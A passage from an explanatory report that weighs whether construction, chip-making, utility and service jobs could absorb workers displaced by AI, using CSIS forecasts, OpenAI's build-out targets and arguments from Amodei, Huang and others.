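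Customers would not spend $4 trillion just to save labour. If 8 million displaced workers had cost their employers $75,000 each, replacing them would save $600 billion a year, less than a sixth of that amount. The rest would have to come from using AI to do work that nobody did before, or to raise output in other ways.

### Forecasts for electricians, chip plants and utilities

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed forecast of construction work. It estimates how many skilled tradespeople the AI build-out will need by 2030 beyond normal growth.

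| Scenario | Model for the scenario | Extra skilled trades jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Dot-com boom and bust, with investment peaking in 2025 | 63,000 |
| Middle | Personal computer, with adoption stabilising around 2028 | More than 100,000 |
| High | Electrification, with heavy investment through 2030 | 140,000 |

Even the high scenario would employ fewer than one in ten of the people displaced if AI eliminated 1 percent of jobs.

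The forecast also casts doubt on OpenAI's 20 percent. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, so 20 percent of that trade alone is 160,000 people, more than CSIS expects the whole industry to need. OpenAI's target is 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. CSIS assumes that each megawatt of data centre takes about five person-years of skilled work, and each megawatt of new generating capacity about six. Building 10 gigawatts of each would take 110,000 person-years, or 22,000 people working for five years.

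CSIS may have set these rates too low. OpenAI expects the 10 gigawatts to cost $500 billion. If a fifth of that went to construction, the trade association's rate of 3,450 jobs per $1 billion would give 345,000 person-years, or 69,000 people for five years. That is still less than half of 160,000. Unless OpenAI meant a narrower group of specialists or counted people who make equipment, its estimate looks much too high.

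Construction companies need many new workers, but mostly to replace people who leave. Associated Builders and Contractors forecast that the industry would have to bring in 349,000 people in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, with retirements accounting for most of the need in 2026. CSIS cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of 81,000 openings a year for electricians until 2034. The occupation's projected growth of 9 percent over the decade accounts for about 7,000 of those openings a year, and the rest come from electricians who retire or change occupation.

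Displaced workers could fill those vacancies if they had time to train. But the vacancies would exist without AI, and young people who would otherwise have taken them would have to look elsewhere. Training places are also scarce. CSIS estimates that a specialised training centre costs $5 million to $10 million. By comparison, OpenAI's agreement with the building unions, which NABTU (2026) announced in March, includes $1.5 million for training and recruitment, according to GBCA.

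Chip plants and power companies could also absorb only a limited number of displaced workers. American makers of chips, components and computers have about 466,000 employees, and utilities have roughly 600,000. Doubling both workforces would add just under 1.1 million jobs, about two-thirds of the number needed if AI displaced 1 percent of workers. Much of that growth would have to come from new American plants that could compete with those in Taiwan and South Korea.

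### When investment levels off

A steady stream of new sites can keep builders in work, as the America First Policy Institute argues, but constant spending supports only a constant number of jobs. If AI displaced more people every year, spending on data centres would have to rise every year to absorb them.

Orders can also fall sharply when growth stops. Suppose data centres hold 50 gigawatts of AI chips, companies add 10 gigawatts a year, and chips last five years. Chip makers then supply 10 gigawatts a year for new sites and 10 to replace worn-out chips. If companies stop expanding at 60 gigawatts, they need only 12 gigawatts of replacements a year. Chip orders fall by 40 percent, and orders for new buildings almost disappear, although every data centre keeps running.

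Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that supply would eventually exceed demand and a period of "digestion" would follow, though not within the next two or three years, as 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. The America First Policy Institute cites a Federal Reserve forecast that data-centre investment will stay strong until at least the end of 2027, even if the economy grows slowly. Neither forecast covers the whole period in which Amodei expects large job losses. If investment fell while AI was displacing more workers, construction workers would be looking for jobs at the same time as office workers.

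### Fewer people to build AI

AI also reduces the number of people needed to build AI. Tawil reports that some leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their coding. Makers of new technology have often cut their own need for labour, as American computer factories did in the decade to 1996, but those factories could not use their computers to do nearly all of their engineers' programming.

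AI labs are still hiring because their sales are growing faster than their productivity. Suppose programming is half the work at a lab with 100 staff, and AI takes over 80% of it. The lab then needs only 60 people for the same output. If its output triples, it needs 180. Automation only slows hiring while sales grow quickly, but it can reduce the number of jobs once growth slows.

AI can already do much of the work in the permanent jobs at AI laboratories and software companies. Current AI can't do most of the work of electricians and pipefitters on data-centre sites, but many of their jobs end when the building opens.

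### Why AI might break the earlier pattern

Computers and the internet created most of their jobs outside the companies that built them, so a small workforce in the industries that build AI need not be a problem in itself. The more serious worry is that AI may also do the new work that appears in other industries.

According to Tawil's summary, Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular industries and left clear roles for people, such as loading or operating a machine. AI, he argues, has improved within a few years, threatens junior workers in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses. A clerk who moves from insurance to accounting may therefore find the same AI there.

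The economist Anton Korinek, who led Anthropic's scenario study, has raised the possibility that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if researchers build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, new tasks restore the demand for labour only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Suppose banks begin offering personal financial plans to millions of customers who could not afford them before. If advisers write the plans, banks hire more advisers. If AI writes the plans and a few people check them, banks may sell far more plans and hire almost no one.

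This argument is stronger than it was a few years ago because AI has recently improved quickly. During 2026, for example, AI agents' success rate on freelance projects rose tenfold. But those projects are work that people can do remotely, so they are a poor guide to AI's progress in nursing, plumbing or running a restaurant.

### Growing demand, physical work and human preference

Optimists reply that demand for many services will grow as AI makes them cheaper or better. Huang uses the example of radiologists. AI now helps read scans, yet demand for radiologists continues to grow, because reading scans is only part of patient care and a more productive hospital can treat more patients. He makes the same argument about nurses.

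The radiology example shows that automating a task doesn't always eliminate the job, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can do most of a job's tasks. Radiologists also have legal protection that clerks lack, because a licensed doctor generally has to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

Some company data also support the optimists. Economists at the finance platform Ramp studied more than 21,000 American firms and found that total headcount grew 10.2 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, according to the America First Policy Institute. Entry-level headcount rose 12 percent among heavy users. But this study, like others of firms that adopt AI, doesn't show that their industries gained jobs.

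Tawil expects construction and food-service workers to be safe from displacement in the immediate future because it is hard to build AI-driven machines that move and handle things reliably. Therapists and judges may keep their jobs because many people want a human in those roles even if AI could do the work. These jobs could multiply if people had more money to spend on care, teaching, restaurants or live entertainment.

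Slow adoption would also help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil quotes, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because firms have to reorganise their work and check that the systems are reliable. If AI displaced 8 million workers over 20 years, that would be about 33,000 a month, and many of the losses could come through retirement. Over five years, it would be 133,000 a month. That is still far fewer than the 1.7 million workers American employers already let go in a typical month, but those workers usually find jobs because other employers have vacancies to fill.

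Whether enough vacancies appear depends partly on who receives the gains from AI. Suppose employers save $600 billion a year by replacing 8 million workers and pay $200 billion of it for AI. If they and their customers spent the remaining $400 billion entirely on the labour of service workers who cost $60,000 a year each, that would support 6.7 million jobs. If they spent half and saved the rest, it would support 3.3 million. In his essay, Amodei proposes wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and, if demand for labour falls permanently, a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Such payments would give more of the money to people who are likely to spend it.
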